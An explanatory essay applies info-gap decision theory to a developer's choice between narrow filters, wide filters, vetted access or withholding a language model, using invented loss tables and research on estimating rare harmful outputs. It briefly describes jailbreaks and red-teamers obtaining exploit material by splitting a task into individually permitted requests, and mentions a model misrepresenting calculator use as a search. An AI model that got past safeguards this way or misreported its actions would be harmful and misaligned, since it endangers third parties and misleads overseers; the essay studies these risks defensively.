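# Choosing safety measures for large language models with info-gap decision theory: what robustness to unknown hazards costs and when it is worth it

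## The decision and the method in outline

Info-gap decision theory is a method for choosing between options when the best available estimates may be badly wrong and nobody can say how wrong. An analyst starts with a result that the decision maker must achieve, then works out how wrong the estimates could be before each option fails to achieve it. The option that can tolerate the largest error ranks first, even if another would do better when the estimates are right. Engineers were the first to use the method, for machines and structures. Choosing safety measures for a large language model, an AI system that answers questions and writes text and code on request, is much the same kind of problem, but there appears to be no published info-gap analysis of it.

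### The developer's choice

The decision maker is a company about to release a new model. The model has many uses, but some of the abilities that make it useful could also help a few people do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks. The company can choose among three kinds of safety measure, or combine them.

A refusal threshold is the level of suspected harm at which the system declines a request. Some systems score each request and refuse everything above a cut-off. Others have no explicit cut-off, but training has made the model tend to refuse past a certain point, and further training shifts that point. A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model called a classifier, that checks what users send or what the main model is about to send and blocks anything on a list of safeguarded subjects. An access restriction applies to people instead of requests.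 The company offers the model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, which is called vetted access.

Real releases combine these measures. When the American company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put classifiers in front of the public version and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model, named Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. The versions described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), released that November, follow the same pattern, and organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted one. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 can either refuse a flagged request or have a less capable model answer it. The user loses less when the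 other model answers, which matters later when someone has to add up what a safety measure takes away.

### Two kinds of error

Each of these measures can fail in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless requests it stops or diverts. Making a given filter stricter lowers the miss rate but raises the false-block rate. Lowering both requires a filter that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

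Harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart, particularly in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about either could come from a researcher or from someone who intends harm, and a capable attacker will take care to sound like a researcher. At launch, the company blocked almost all biology queries. It accepted a wide safety margin, a band of requests that are very probably harmless but that the filter stops anyway to catch the harmful ones near the boundary. Two months later, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, the company narrowed the margin. In its own tests, this cut the number of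 biology requests that went to the weaker model by about 85%.

The two errors differ in how much harm they do and whom they affect. A miss may do no damage, since many people who ask for something dangerous never act on the answer, but it may also contribute to an attack that harms people who have never used the model. A false block usually wastes a little of one user's time or leaves them with a somewhat worse answer. But harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even with a low false-block rate, the number of harmless requests blocked can exceed the total number of harmful requests.

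Averages also don't show who loses most. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards came into play in fewer than 5% of sessions. That was a small burden for someone drafting letters or analysing accounts, but a much larger one for a virologist. Even after the August update, Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development, and on its support page it tells people doing security work to expect to be diverted often to a weaker model. Some of the people who lose most would have used the model to develop treatments or defend networks, so a false block can also make people less safe.

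### Risk and deep uncertainty

If the company knew how often each error would occur and how much damage each would do, it could calculate the expected loss of each measure and pick the lowest. It can come close to this for false blocks by running a proposed filter on a large sample of ordinary traffic and having people check what the filter stopped and count the mistakes. It can also count misses, but only for attacks its testers already know or manage to invent.

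In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where the probabilities are known and an insurer can therefore set a price, from "true uncertainty", where they are not known. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference in 1961 with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People who want to draw a red ball usually prefer the first urn. Policy analysts now speak of deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as cases where experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the system works, the probabilities of its uncertain elements, and how to value the possible outcomes.

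Novel misuse of a new AI model arguably meets all three conditions. The probabilities are the clearest case. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, go through three ways of giving a probability a meaning, and each runs into trouble here:

- A probability can be a matter of logic. Two fair dice can fall in 36 equally likely ways, six of which add up to seven, so the chance of a seven is one in six. Nobody can write out the list of ways to misuse a language model, let alone show that they are equally likely.
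- It can come from a record of past cases. If 300 men out of 10,000 develop prostate cancer, a doctor may put the chance for a similar man at 3%. A model on the eve of release has no record, and the records of earlier models show what people did with weaker tools.
- It can express personal confidence, as when a baseball fan gives the Yankees a 25% chance of winning the World Series. A security expert can produce a figure of this sort for misuse. The difficulty is knowing what to make of it when another expert's figure is ten times larger and no tally of cases exists to settle the matter.

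How the system works is also uncertain, because adversaries adapt to safeguards. Anthropic expected those who stood to profit from cyberattacks to look for ways around them, and tests run before release can't cover methods that people devise afterwards in response to the filter. Values may differ too, since a patient group and a biosecurity official may agree on every fact and still disagree about how much delay to medical research is acceptable for a somewhat smaller chance of a catastrophe.

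Fable 5 shows how quickly an estimate from before release can go out of date. An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak (a general-purpose trick for getting past the safeguards), although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. About three weeks after the launch, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls and that the company had added a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure gives a good estimate of the miss rate for one known technique, but much less information about the next one.

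Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between risk and deep uncertainty is not sharp. Even the odds on a throw of dice depend on whether the dice are fair and whether somebody sneezes. The practical test is whether more information would make an estimate trustworthy. A larger sample of traffic does this for false blocks, but when the concern is misuse that nobody has thought of yet, a larger sample of known attacks helps only to the extent that future attacks resemble them.

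### Where info-gap theory comes from and what it contains

Yakov Ben-Haim, a professor at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, developed info-gap theory for problems in which probabilities were hard to obtain. Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?* traces its development through four stages: the assay of materials, mechanical systems, mechanical reliability and a general theory of decision. The central idea came from the third stage, which also produced a book by Ben-Haim in 1996. Reliability engineers had traditionally tried to compute the probability that a machine would do its job. But as Technion's *Mechanical Reliability* explains, many of the uncertainties in a machine come from unfamiliar environments, new materials or new uses of existing technology, and verifying a probability distribution for them can be very laborious. Ben-Haim proposed measuring instead how wrong the data and models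 could be before the design stopped meeting its specification. Books in 2001 and 2006 extended this to decisions in general. Schwartz and colleagues list applications including a programme to preserve a rare species, the setting of monetary policy and the inspection of shipping containers at ports.

The name "info-gap" refers to the gap between what a decision maker knows and what they would need to know to choose with confidence. Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* sets out the three components of an info-gap analysis.

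The first is a system model, which links each option to its results. For the developer, this could be a formula that calculates harm from a filter's settings and the amount of attempted misuse. The second is a requirement, the worst result that the decision maker will accept. The third is an uncertainty model. It starts from the nominal estimate, the best available estimate of the uncertain quantity, such as the miss rate that testers measured before release. The analyst draws a series of ranges around this estimate, each containing the one before. The size of the range under consideration is the horizon of uncertainty, written *h*. At *h* = 0 the estimate is exactly right, and as *h* grows the truth may lie further from it.

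No range in the series counts as the last, because the analyst does not claim to know the worst case. This holds even for a miss rate, which cannot exceed 100%. The Technion outline explains that this ceiling comes from the definition of a probability and gives no information about the event itself. A developer therefore learns nothing about attackers from it.

With the three components in place, the analyst can compute the robustness of each option, which is the largest horizon of uncertainty up to which the option always meets the requirement. "Always" is a strong word here. The option has to meet the requirement at every point within the range, including the least favourable one. Choosing the option that meets the requirement with the greatest robustness is called robust satisficing. (The theory also has a counterpart to robustness, opportuneness, for decision makers who hope to profit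 from a pleasant surprise. It has little bearing on a developer whose concern is harm.)

"Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Simon had in mind the limits of human attention and calculation. Schwartz and colleagues defend robust satisficing because the information needed to find the best option is unavailable, a reason that would apply even to a person with unlimited powers of calculation. They also point out that a robust satisficer still maximizes something, namely confidence in an acceptable outcome rather than the outcome itself. An optimizer instead picks the option that is best under the nominal estimate, or under the probabilities if there are any.

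The two can differ most when one option is new. Ben-Haim (2024), in *Info-Gap Theory*, calls this an innovation dilemma. The innovation is expected to do better than the standard approach, but it may also turn out much worse because people know less about it. A developer might face this dilemma when choosing between a newly trained filter that makes fine distinctions and a crude block on an entire subject. The new filter may have better test results but fail in less familiar ways.

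### Catching a train

Suppose a traveller in an unfamiliar city has to catch a train at 9:00 and thinks the taxi ride to the station takes 30 minutes. The nominal estimate is 30 minutes, the requirement is to reach the platform by 9:00, and the system model adds the ride time to the departure time to get the arrival time.

| Departure | Wait at the station if the estimate is right | Delay the traveller can absorb (robustness) |
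|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | none | none |
| 8:25 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 8:00 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

An optimizer who trusts the estimate leaves at 8:30 and wastes no time, but a single red light makes them miss the train. *A First Look* (Ben-Haim, 2010) illustrates this general feature of the method with a similar example. Robustness falls to zero when the decision maker demands exactly the result that the estimate predicts, and anyone who wants more robustness has to settle for less performance. Leaving at 8:00 instead of 8:25 adds 25 minutes of tolerance, but if the ride does take half an hour, it also adds 25 minutes of waiting at the station. That extra wait is the price of robustness, which is the performance given up, on the best estimate, by taking the more robust option.

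A commuter who had made the same trip every day for a year would not need this analysis, because a year of journey times gives a fair idea of how often the ride takes longer than 35 minutes. The visitor has no such record. The table shows that one departure tolerates a delay of 5 minutes and another a delay of 30, but not whether delays of more than 5 minutes ever happen in this city. If they never do, the visitor could have slept for all or most of the extra half-hour. If a closed bridge can add an hour, leaving at 8:00 is not early enough. The table also doesn't show whether another train leaves at 9:10, which would make the precaution rather pointless. Critics of info-gap theory raise a version of the first problem, and dispute whether tolerance measured outwards from a poor estimate is any guide to events far away from it.

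The developer's case is also harder than the traveller's because the developer is choosing for other people. The traveller who waits on the bench is the one who would have missed the train, and can decide whether the wait is worth it. When a developer widens a safety margin, biologists, security engineers and patients with questions about their laboratory results lose some of the model's help, while the protection goes to everybody, most of whom will never know they had it. So the developer needs to know when a greater tolerance for error justifies what ordinary users lose, and whether an info-gap analysis can settle that or only set out the trade-off for someone else to judge.

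## Step one: state the requirement and the best estimate

The traveller could easily get a requirement and a nominal estimate, because the railway had set the departure time and anyone in the city could give a rough figure for the taxi ride. Both are harder for a developer. It has to decide how bad a successful misuse is compared with a blocked user before it can say how much of either to accept, and its estimate of the miss rate concerns events that testers hardly ever see.

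### One loss for both errors

The usual way to put different harms on one scale is to multiply how often each happens by how much damage it does, and add up the products. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give this as the standard definition of risk, with one term for every adverse event that could occur. They think it impractical for language models, because nobody can list all the events and adversaries adapt. A developer can shorten the sum to two terms, one for harmful requests that succeed and one for harmless requests that the safety measure stops:

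loss = (harmful attempts × miss rate × cost of a misuse) + (harmless requests × false-block rate × cost of a block)

Shortening the sum does not answer the objection, because the miss rate and the cost of a misuse still depend on events that nobody has listed. Both numbers could therefore be badly wrong.

In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 harmful attempts and 1,000,000 harmless requests each month. Each successful misuse causes a loss of 1,000 units, and each blocked harmless request causes a loss of 1 unit. The company can add a narrow filter, add a wide filter, limit access to vetted users, or withhold the model.

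| Option | False-block rate | Loss to harmless users | Miss rate | Successful misuses a month | Loss from misuse | Nominal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 0.2% | 2,000 | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Wide filter | 1.5% | 15,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 2,000 | 17,000 |
| Vetted access | – | 40,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 500 | 40,500 |
| Withhold the model | – | 60,000 | – | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |

The narrow filter lets through 1% of 1,000 harmful attempts, or 10, for a loss of 10,000 units. It also blocks 0.2% of 1,000,000 harmless requests, or 2,000, which adds a loss of 2,000 units. The wide filter lets only 2 harmful attempts through but blocks 15,000 harmless requests. Most of the requests that each filter blocks are harmless (2,000 of 2,990 for the narrow filter and 15,000 of 15,998 for the wide one).

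The example doesn't use a false-block rate to calculate the losses to harmless users under vetted access and withholding, because it assumes that people who know in advance that they can't have the new model will use the company's older one, which handles most requests about as well. The average loss from withholding is therefore only 0.06 units per request, whereas counting each of the million harmless requests as a block would give a total loss of 1,000,000 units. The 40,000 units for vetted access are the loss to users who fail the identity check or don't bother with it. The example also assumes that the older model is of no use to attackers, so the loss from withholding is 60,000 units whatever they do.

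### What a misuse costs compared with a block

The narrow filter has the lowest nominal loss, but this depends on how much loss is assigned to each misuse. Above 1,625 units per misuse, the wide filter does better. Above about 16,700, vetted access has the lowest loss, and above 40,000 the company should not release the model. Two people who agree on every measured rate will therefore choose different filters if one thinks a typical misuse is as bad as 1,000 blocked requests and the other thinks it is as bad as 2,000.

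An average harm of 1,000 units per misuse could describe misuses that are all about equally bad, or 999 in every 1,000 that do no damage and one that does 1,000,000 units of damage. In the second case, the narrow filter's expected loss from misuse is still 10,000 units a month, but nearly every month passes without damage and a disaster happens about once in eight years. A company might reasonably consider that worse than a steady loss of 10,000 a month. It could give each hazard class its own term and average harm in the loss calculation, but it would then need a separate miss rate for each class.

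The loss from a misuse also includes only the harm that the model contributed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. In ten sessions the testers got useful material by splitting the job into requests that were individually defensive or educational, which the company's policy allows. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps, and Anthropic expected weaker models to do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. Evaluators have to decide whether to count those four sessions as misuses before they can calculate a miss rate.

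Assigning a weight to each block raises similar problems. The total is 15,000 whether the wide filter blocks 15,000 different people once each or 300 virologists fifty times each. And some people would refuse to weigh blocks against deaths at all, because they don't believe that any number of annoyed users is as bad as one death.

### Two requirements instead of a price

A developer that can't justify a particular tradeoff between successful misuses and loss to harmless users can set a limit on each instead. Suppose it accepts at most 5 successful misuses a month and at most 20,000 units of loss. Even if the estimates are exactly right, the narrow filter exceeds the misuse limit, and vetted access and withholding exceed the loss limit, so only the wide filter is left. An option's robustness is then the size of the smallest error in the estimates that would make it exceed either limit.

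Setting limits doesn't require anyone to state how many harmless requests they would block to prevent one misuse, but the limits still imply a number. Ruling out the narrow filter means blocking 13,000 more harmless requests to prevent 8 misuses, or 1,625 per misuse, which is the ratio at which the two filters came out equal earlier. Fixed limits are also crude, because a measure that let through 6 misuses and blocked no harmless requests would fail, while one that let through 5 and blocked 20,000 would pass.

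Separate limits make most sense when different people have authority over the two harms, for example when a regulator limits misuse and the company decides how much inconvenience its customers will accept. A single loss is easier to work with when one decision maker is responsible for both, provided that the relative weight of the two harms is visible and others can try a different one.

### Where an estimate of the miss rate comes from

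Testers have to supply the harmful requests themselves, so a measured miss rate depends on which requests they choose and how they send them.

Anthropic's standard test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the company's developer interface, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful prompts (margin of error ±0.73 percentage points). On the company's website, where standing instructions precede each conversation, the figure was 99.53% (±0.08). The miss rates were therefore about 5.3% and 0.5%, in both cases with the separate filters that protect the public version switched off. The grading was also strict, counting some replies that discouraged drug use as failures because they contained procedural detail. The margins of error allow for chance variation in the test, but not for a different grader or set of prompts.

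*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a claim about failure has to specify the users and the conditions of use. To test a new model under realistic conditions, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with OpenAI's previous models, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the new model misbehaved and, after its release, compared the count with what happened in real use.

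Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted this behavior in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. In the invented example, a fivefold error in the narrow filter's miss rate, 5% instead of 1%, would raise its loss from 12,000 to 52,000.

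Forecasts of misuse are likely to be worse than this. Replayed conversations come from people using an older model, so they include few serious attackers and no methods that attackers devised for the new one. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the forecasts would stay accurate if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

### Why rare failures are hard to measure

A small difference in reliability can mean a large difference in the number of failures. In a million requests, a system fails 1,000 times at 99.9% reliability and 10 times at 99.999%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this contrast to argue for better measurement. A test of a few hundred requests will usually show no failures at either level. Even a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

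When a test finds no failures, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934, gives an upper limit on the true failure rate. After *n* attempts without a failure, the 95% limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). Showing that a miss rate is below the narrow filter's 1% takes 368 attempts without a miss. Showing that it is below the wide filter's 0.2% takes 1,843, and showing that it is below the 0.05% under vetted access takes 7,376. If the test finds even one miss, more attempts are needed.

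In one real test, according to Anthropic, the testing firm Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get useful information out of Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful questions and failed every time. The formula for the limit assumes that the questions are a random sample of future attempts, which these were not. It also assumes that each attempt is independent of the others, which is not true of an attacker who learns from each failure. Even if both assumptions held, the limit would be 3.6%, well above the narrow filter's nominal rate.

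*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) meets these conditions by narrowing the question to how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a list of possibilities with different probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and each run is an independent draw. In one experiment, the researchers asked a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for the ingredients of an explosive. They allowed it 1,000 tokens in total, enough for about 70 short answers, and none of the sampled answers was harmful. At one setting, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from zero to 4.9%.

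To get a lower bound above zero, they treated the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. Their program follows the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. This total can't exceed the true probability, because the program can miss harmful answers but never counts harmless ones. At the same setting, the total was about 0.00006%. So the true probability was between about 0.00006% and 4.9%, and the upper bound was about 80,000 times the lower one.

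The lower bound holds regardless of luck in sampling, but it depends on the labeller recognizing harm correctly and on the rule that an answer, once harmful, stays harmful however it continues. The labeller in this experiment only checked for three listed chemicals, so it would have counted a refusal that named one as harmful. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings. A larger difficulty for a developer is that a lower bound can show that a model breaks a requirement but not that it meets one. Showing that it meets one requires an upper bound, which the tree search does not tighten.

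Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful answer in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful questions to five small models. When they took one answer to each question, always choosing the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they drew 10,000 answers to each question, as an attacker who can keep retrying might, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

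Because drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, the researchers altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version and then corrected for the change. If the altered version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It works only if the altered version can produce every answer that the original can. It also requires the model's weights, which the developer has but outside testers usually don't, and an AI judge to decide which answers are harmful, which it sometimes gets wrong.

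Even an accurate estimate for one question is a poor guide to the next. Angell and colleagues had another model reword questions without trying to trick the model being tested. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the worst of 25 rewordings. They could still forecast the worst cases in a set of questions from a random sample of that set. For instance, if one question in 10,000 carries a risk above some level, the probability that a month of 1,000 attempts includes at least one such question is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. The forecast assumes that future questions come from the same source as the tested ones, but attackers choose their questions because they work.

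Deliberately searching for failures, or red teaming, is closer to what attackers do, but it doesn't estimate the probability of failure. Testers pick prompts because they are likely to succeed, so they learn that a weakness exists but not how often anyone will trigger it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do estimate a probability by generating prompts through a fixed random process and moving step by step towards the worst responses. Their method doesn't require access to the model's weights and can use as few as 200 trials. But they tested for rambling and repetition, not misuse, and they warn that their figures do not estimate how common a behaviour is in real use.

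All these methods measure the model's own answers, but a harmful request also has to get past the filter. If the model answers 5% of harmful requests and the filter misses 2%, the combined miss rate is 2% in the worst case, because a disguise that gets a request past the filter may well work on the model too. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.1%, which is right only if the failures are unrelated.

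A careful developer could produce figures like the 1%, 0.2% and 0.05% in the example, but the analysis still has to allow for how far wrong they could be.

### Who sets the critical value

The critical value is the requirement written as a loss. In the example, any useful value lies between 12,000 and 60,000 units a month. Below 12,000, no option qualifies even if every estimate is right. At 60,000 or more, withholding the model always qualifies, because its loss is 60,000 however wrong the estimates are. A company that wants to release the model therefore needs a reason to set the critical value below 60,000.

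In practice, developers mostly decide for themselves what is acceptable. Anthropic, for example, assesses cyber risk in two tiers, which it set out in a document it wrote to comply with a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. Developers have a motive to be lenient about misuse, because they lose customers through false blocks, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people.

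Developers usually publish capability thresholds, which describe what a model could help someone do. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached only the lower threshold. Reaching a threshold leads to stronger safeguards, such as classifiers and access controls.

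*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats each such threshold as an implicit risk tolerance. But a threshold describes the model without its safeguards, while a critical value limits the harm that remains with them in place. A company can know that its model has passed a threshold and still have no rule for deciding whether 10 successful misuses a month are too many. Anthropic calls the remaining risk from chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible". In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. Without a stated maximum, an outsider can't tell how much of the acceptable risk that increase used up.

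The same evaluation scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance and recommended that it state the most risk it would accept in each domain, preferably as a probability and a severity. Developers can fairly reply that they can test a capability before release, whereas a stated probability of catastrophe would rest on estimates that nobody can check. Info-gap theory partly avoids this problem because it needs a limit on the loss but no probability, though someone still has to choose the limit.

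### Choosing the value after seeing the results

Risk managers normally settle the criteria first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process, taken from international standards, in which an organization sets its criteria at the planning stage and later judges the risks against them.

In the example, the order matters because a manager who has already seen the nominal losses can choose a critical value that favors the narrow filter. Setting it at 15,000 is enough, because every other option then fails even if the estimates are correct. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, a critical guide to the method, describes the assumption that every option meets the requirement under the estimate as "just a technicality", but here the choice depends on whether it holds. A colleague who would prefer not to release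 the model can get that result with a critical value of 60,000. Both can present their preferred option as the most robust without altering any data.

Writing the value down before the tests makes this harder. Williams and colleagues did something similar with their forecasts, registering three hypotheses before they looked at the results for GPT-5.4. One was that their method would beat simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour stays as common as it was in the previous model. The results did not support this hypothesis. But the method did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially, and researchers free to choose their test afterwards could have reported only those.

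A developer may still have good reason to change the value later, for instance if no option meets it or if the tests reveal a kind of harm that nobody had considered. It should then publish both values and explain the change, so that others can check whether it altered the ranking of the options.

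## Step two: describe how wrong the estimate could be

The developer now has a loss formula, a critical value and an estimated miss rate for each safety measure. Next it must decide which other miss rates to consider and how to define their distance from the estimate. Info-gap analysis does not assign probabilities to these miss rates.

### A family of sets

Write *ũ* for the nominal estimate and *u* for the true value, which nobody knows. An info-gap model is a family of sets, one for every horizon of uncertainty *h* from zero upwards. The set U(*h*) contains all the values of *u* that the analyst considers at that horizon. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty*, gives the sets two properties:

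- Contraction: U(0) = {*ũ*}. At a horizon of zero, the set contains only the estimate.
- Nesting: if *h* is smaller than *h*′, then U(*h*) ⊆ U(*h*′). A larger horizon keeps every value that a smaller one allowed, and usually adds more.

*Set-Models of Information-Gap Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 1999) listed two more axioms, under which the sets grow in proportion to *h* and keep their shape when the estimate moves. Ben-Haim's later lectures leave them out, and even *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), which attacks the theory, treats contraction and nesting as the only axioms that matter. Omitting the two axioms suits the developer, because a miss rate can't fall below zero, so its range can't keep growing in proportion to *h*.

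The horizon is not a probability, so an *h* of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance. The 1999 paper proves that the size of a set can't determine its probability. If it did, sets of equal size around different estimates would all be equally probable. An unlimited space has room for any number of such sets without overlap, and since their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, each must be zero. But a sequence of growing sets eventually covers the whole space, which has a probability of 1, and this would be impossible if every set in the sequence had a probability of zero. The proof doesn't strictly apply to miss rates, which lie between 0 and 100%. An analyst with grounds for doing so can also still assign probabilities to the sets around one particular estimate.

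Ben-Haim argues that ignorance is not a kind of probability, so someone without such grounds should not treat every value in a range as equally likely. He uses an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes about the density of a material, and the same problem arises with miss rates. Suppose the developer knows only that the miss rate is between 1% and 5%, so that an attacker succeeds on average once in every 20 to 100 attempts. If all miss rates in the range are equally likely, there is a 75% chance that the true one is at least 2%. If all numbers of attempts from 20 to 100 are equally likely, there is a 37.5% chance that the true number is 50 or fewer. A 2% miss rate means one success in 50 attempts, so the two assumptions give different probabilities for the same event.

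### Fractional-error, envelope and energy-bound models

The two axioms allow sets of many shapes. Ben-Haim advises choosing the strictest family consistent with what the analyst already knows, so each type of model reflects a different state of knowledge.

A fractional-error model contains every value for which |*u* − *ũ*| / *ũ* ≤ *h*. It requires an estimate and a reason to think that errors grow in proportion to the estimate. Ben-Haim uses it for the rate at which natural processes remove toxic waste from a river, where scientists have a formula but no idea how far off it is. For an estimated miss rate of 1%, a horizon of 4 covers every rate from zero to 5%. The model fails if testers found no misses, because the estimate is zero and the fraction is undefined.

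An envelope-bound model contains every value for which |*u* − *ũ*| ≤ *hψ*. The analyst knows the relative sizes of the possible errors, *ψ*, but not their overall size, *h*. If only a filter's first month in use were uncertain, *ψ* could be 1 during that month and zero afterwards. Setting *ψ* equal to the estimate gives the fractional-error model. Majidi, Mohammadi-Ivatloo and Soroudi (2019) found in *Application of Information Gap Decision Theory in Practical Energy Problems* that the envelope model is one of the most popular types in studies of energy systems.

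Energy-bound models suit brief disturbances such as earthquakes, storms and currency swings. They contain every course of events *u*(*t*) whose deviation from the estimate *ũ*(*t*) satisfies ∫[*u*(*t*) − *ũ*(*t*)]² d*t* ≤ *h*². This limits the total squared deviation but allows the deviation to be very large for a moment. *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load* (Ben-Haim, 2024) applies such a model to a beam fixed at one end, under a load that may vary rapidly and differ greatly from the expected one.

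A jailbreak that spreads for a few days until the company blocks it looks like a disturbance of this kind. But a miss rate 10 percentage points too high for one day has the same "energy" as one 1 point too high for 100 days, because 10² × 1 = 1² × 100. With a steady flow of attempts, the longer episode lets through ten times as many extra harmful requests. Squaring the deviation makes sense for a vibrating beam, but the loss from misuse rises in proportion to the miss rate. A developer concerned about short bursts would do better to limit the sum of the daily deviations, not of their squares.

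Another option, the slope-bound model, limits how quickly the true value can move away from the estimate. It is a poor fit for a filter, because the filter's miss rate can jump overnight when somebody publishes a way around it.

### The scales in the example

The invented example uses an envelope model, in which the true miss rate may differ from its estimate by up to *h* times a scale. The scale is 4 percentage points for the narrow filter, 1 for the wide filter and 0.2 for vetted access. The sets exclude miss rates below zero or above 100%.

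| Option | Scale (percentage points) | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 1 | *h* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 4 | 1% | 0.6–1.4% | 0–3% | 0–5% | 0–9% |
| Wide filter | 1 | 0.2% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.7% | 0–1.2% | 0–2.2% |
| Vetted access | 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.03–0.07% | 0–0.15% | 0–0.25% | 0–0.45% |

Withholding the model has no uncertainty in this example, so its set contains a single value at every horizon, which the nesting axiom permits.

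Everything else in the loss formula stays at its estimate, including the number of harmful attempts, the cost of a misuse and the false-block rates. A fuller model could give each of these its own scale. The false-block rates could have a small one, because the company can measure them on ordinary traffic.

The scales determine how errors in one option compare with errors in another. In the example, a miss rate 4 points above the estimate for the narrow filter counts as the same size of error as a miss rate 1 point above the estimate for the wide filter. Halving an option's scale doubles its robustness, because each unit of *h* then represents half as large an error. A manager who wants the narrow filter to win can therefore argue for a smaller scale without changing the test results.

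Different scales are reasonable if the measures fail in different ways. The narrow filter depends on fine distinctions between similar requests, so rewording a request may defeat it. The wide filter blocks a whole subject, so an attacker has to hide what the request is about. Vetted access fails when someone lies about their purpose or steals an account, which takes more effort than rewording a request. In an engineering example about how long a system takes to recover from a disruption, Ben-Haim similarly treats an innovative design as more uncertain than the established one.

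The choice of variable also matters. The developer could describe the narrow filter's 1% miss rate as 100 attempts per success and set the scale at 80 attempts. At *h* = 1 the worst case would be 20 attempts per success, or 5%, the same as in the table. But at *h* = 0.5 it would be 60 attempts, or about 1.7% instead of 3%. By *h* = 1.24 every attempt would succeed in the worst case, compared with just under 6% in the original model. Ben-Haim's objection to equal probabilities therefore applies to info-gap models too, because distance from the estimate depends on which variable the analyst uses. This can change which of two options appears more robust.

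### Evidence for a scale

The size of the test gives a first estimate of the possible error. Suppose each test had exactly one miss, in 100 attempts for the narrow filter, 500 for the wide filter and 2,000 for vetted access. The Clopper–Pearson upper limits would be about 5.4%, 1.1% and 0.28%. These are 4.4, 0.9 and 0.23 percentage points above the estimates, close to the scales in the example. But the limits account only for sampling error.

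A company could measure how much each measure weakens under attack by having the same red team work against each one for the same number of hours and recording how far the miss rate rises. If disguised requests got through 5% of the time with the narrow filter, 1.2% with the wide filter and 0.25% with vetted access, the increases would be 4, 1 and 0.2 percentage points. A horizon of 1 would then stand for the increases that this much red teaming causes. The hours have to be equal because a filter attacked for an afternoon would look sturdier than it is when compared with one attacked for a week.

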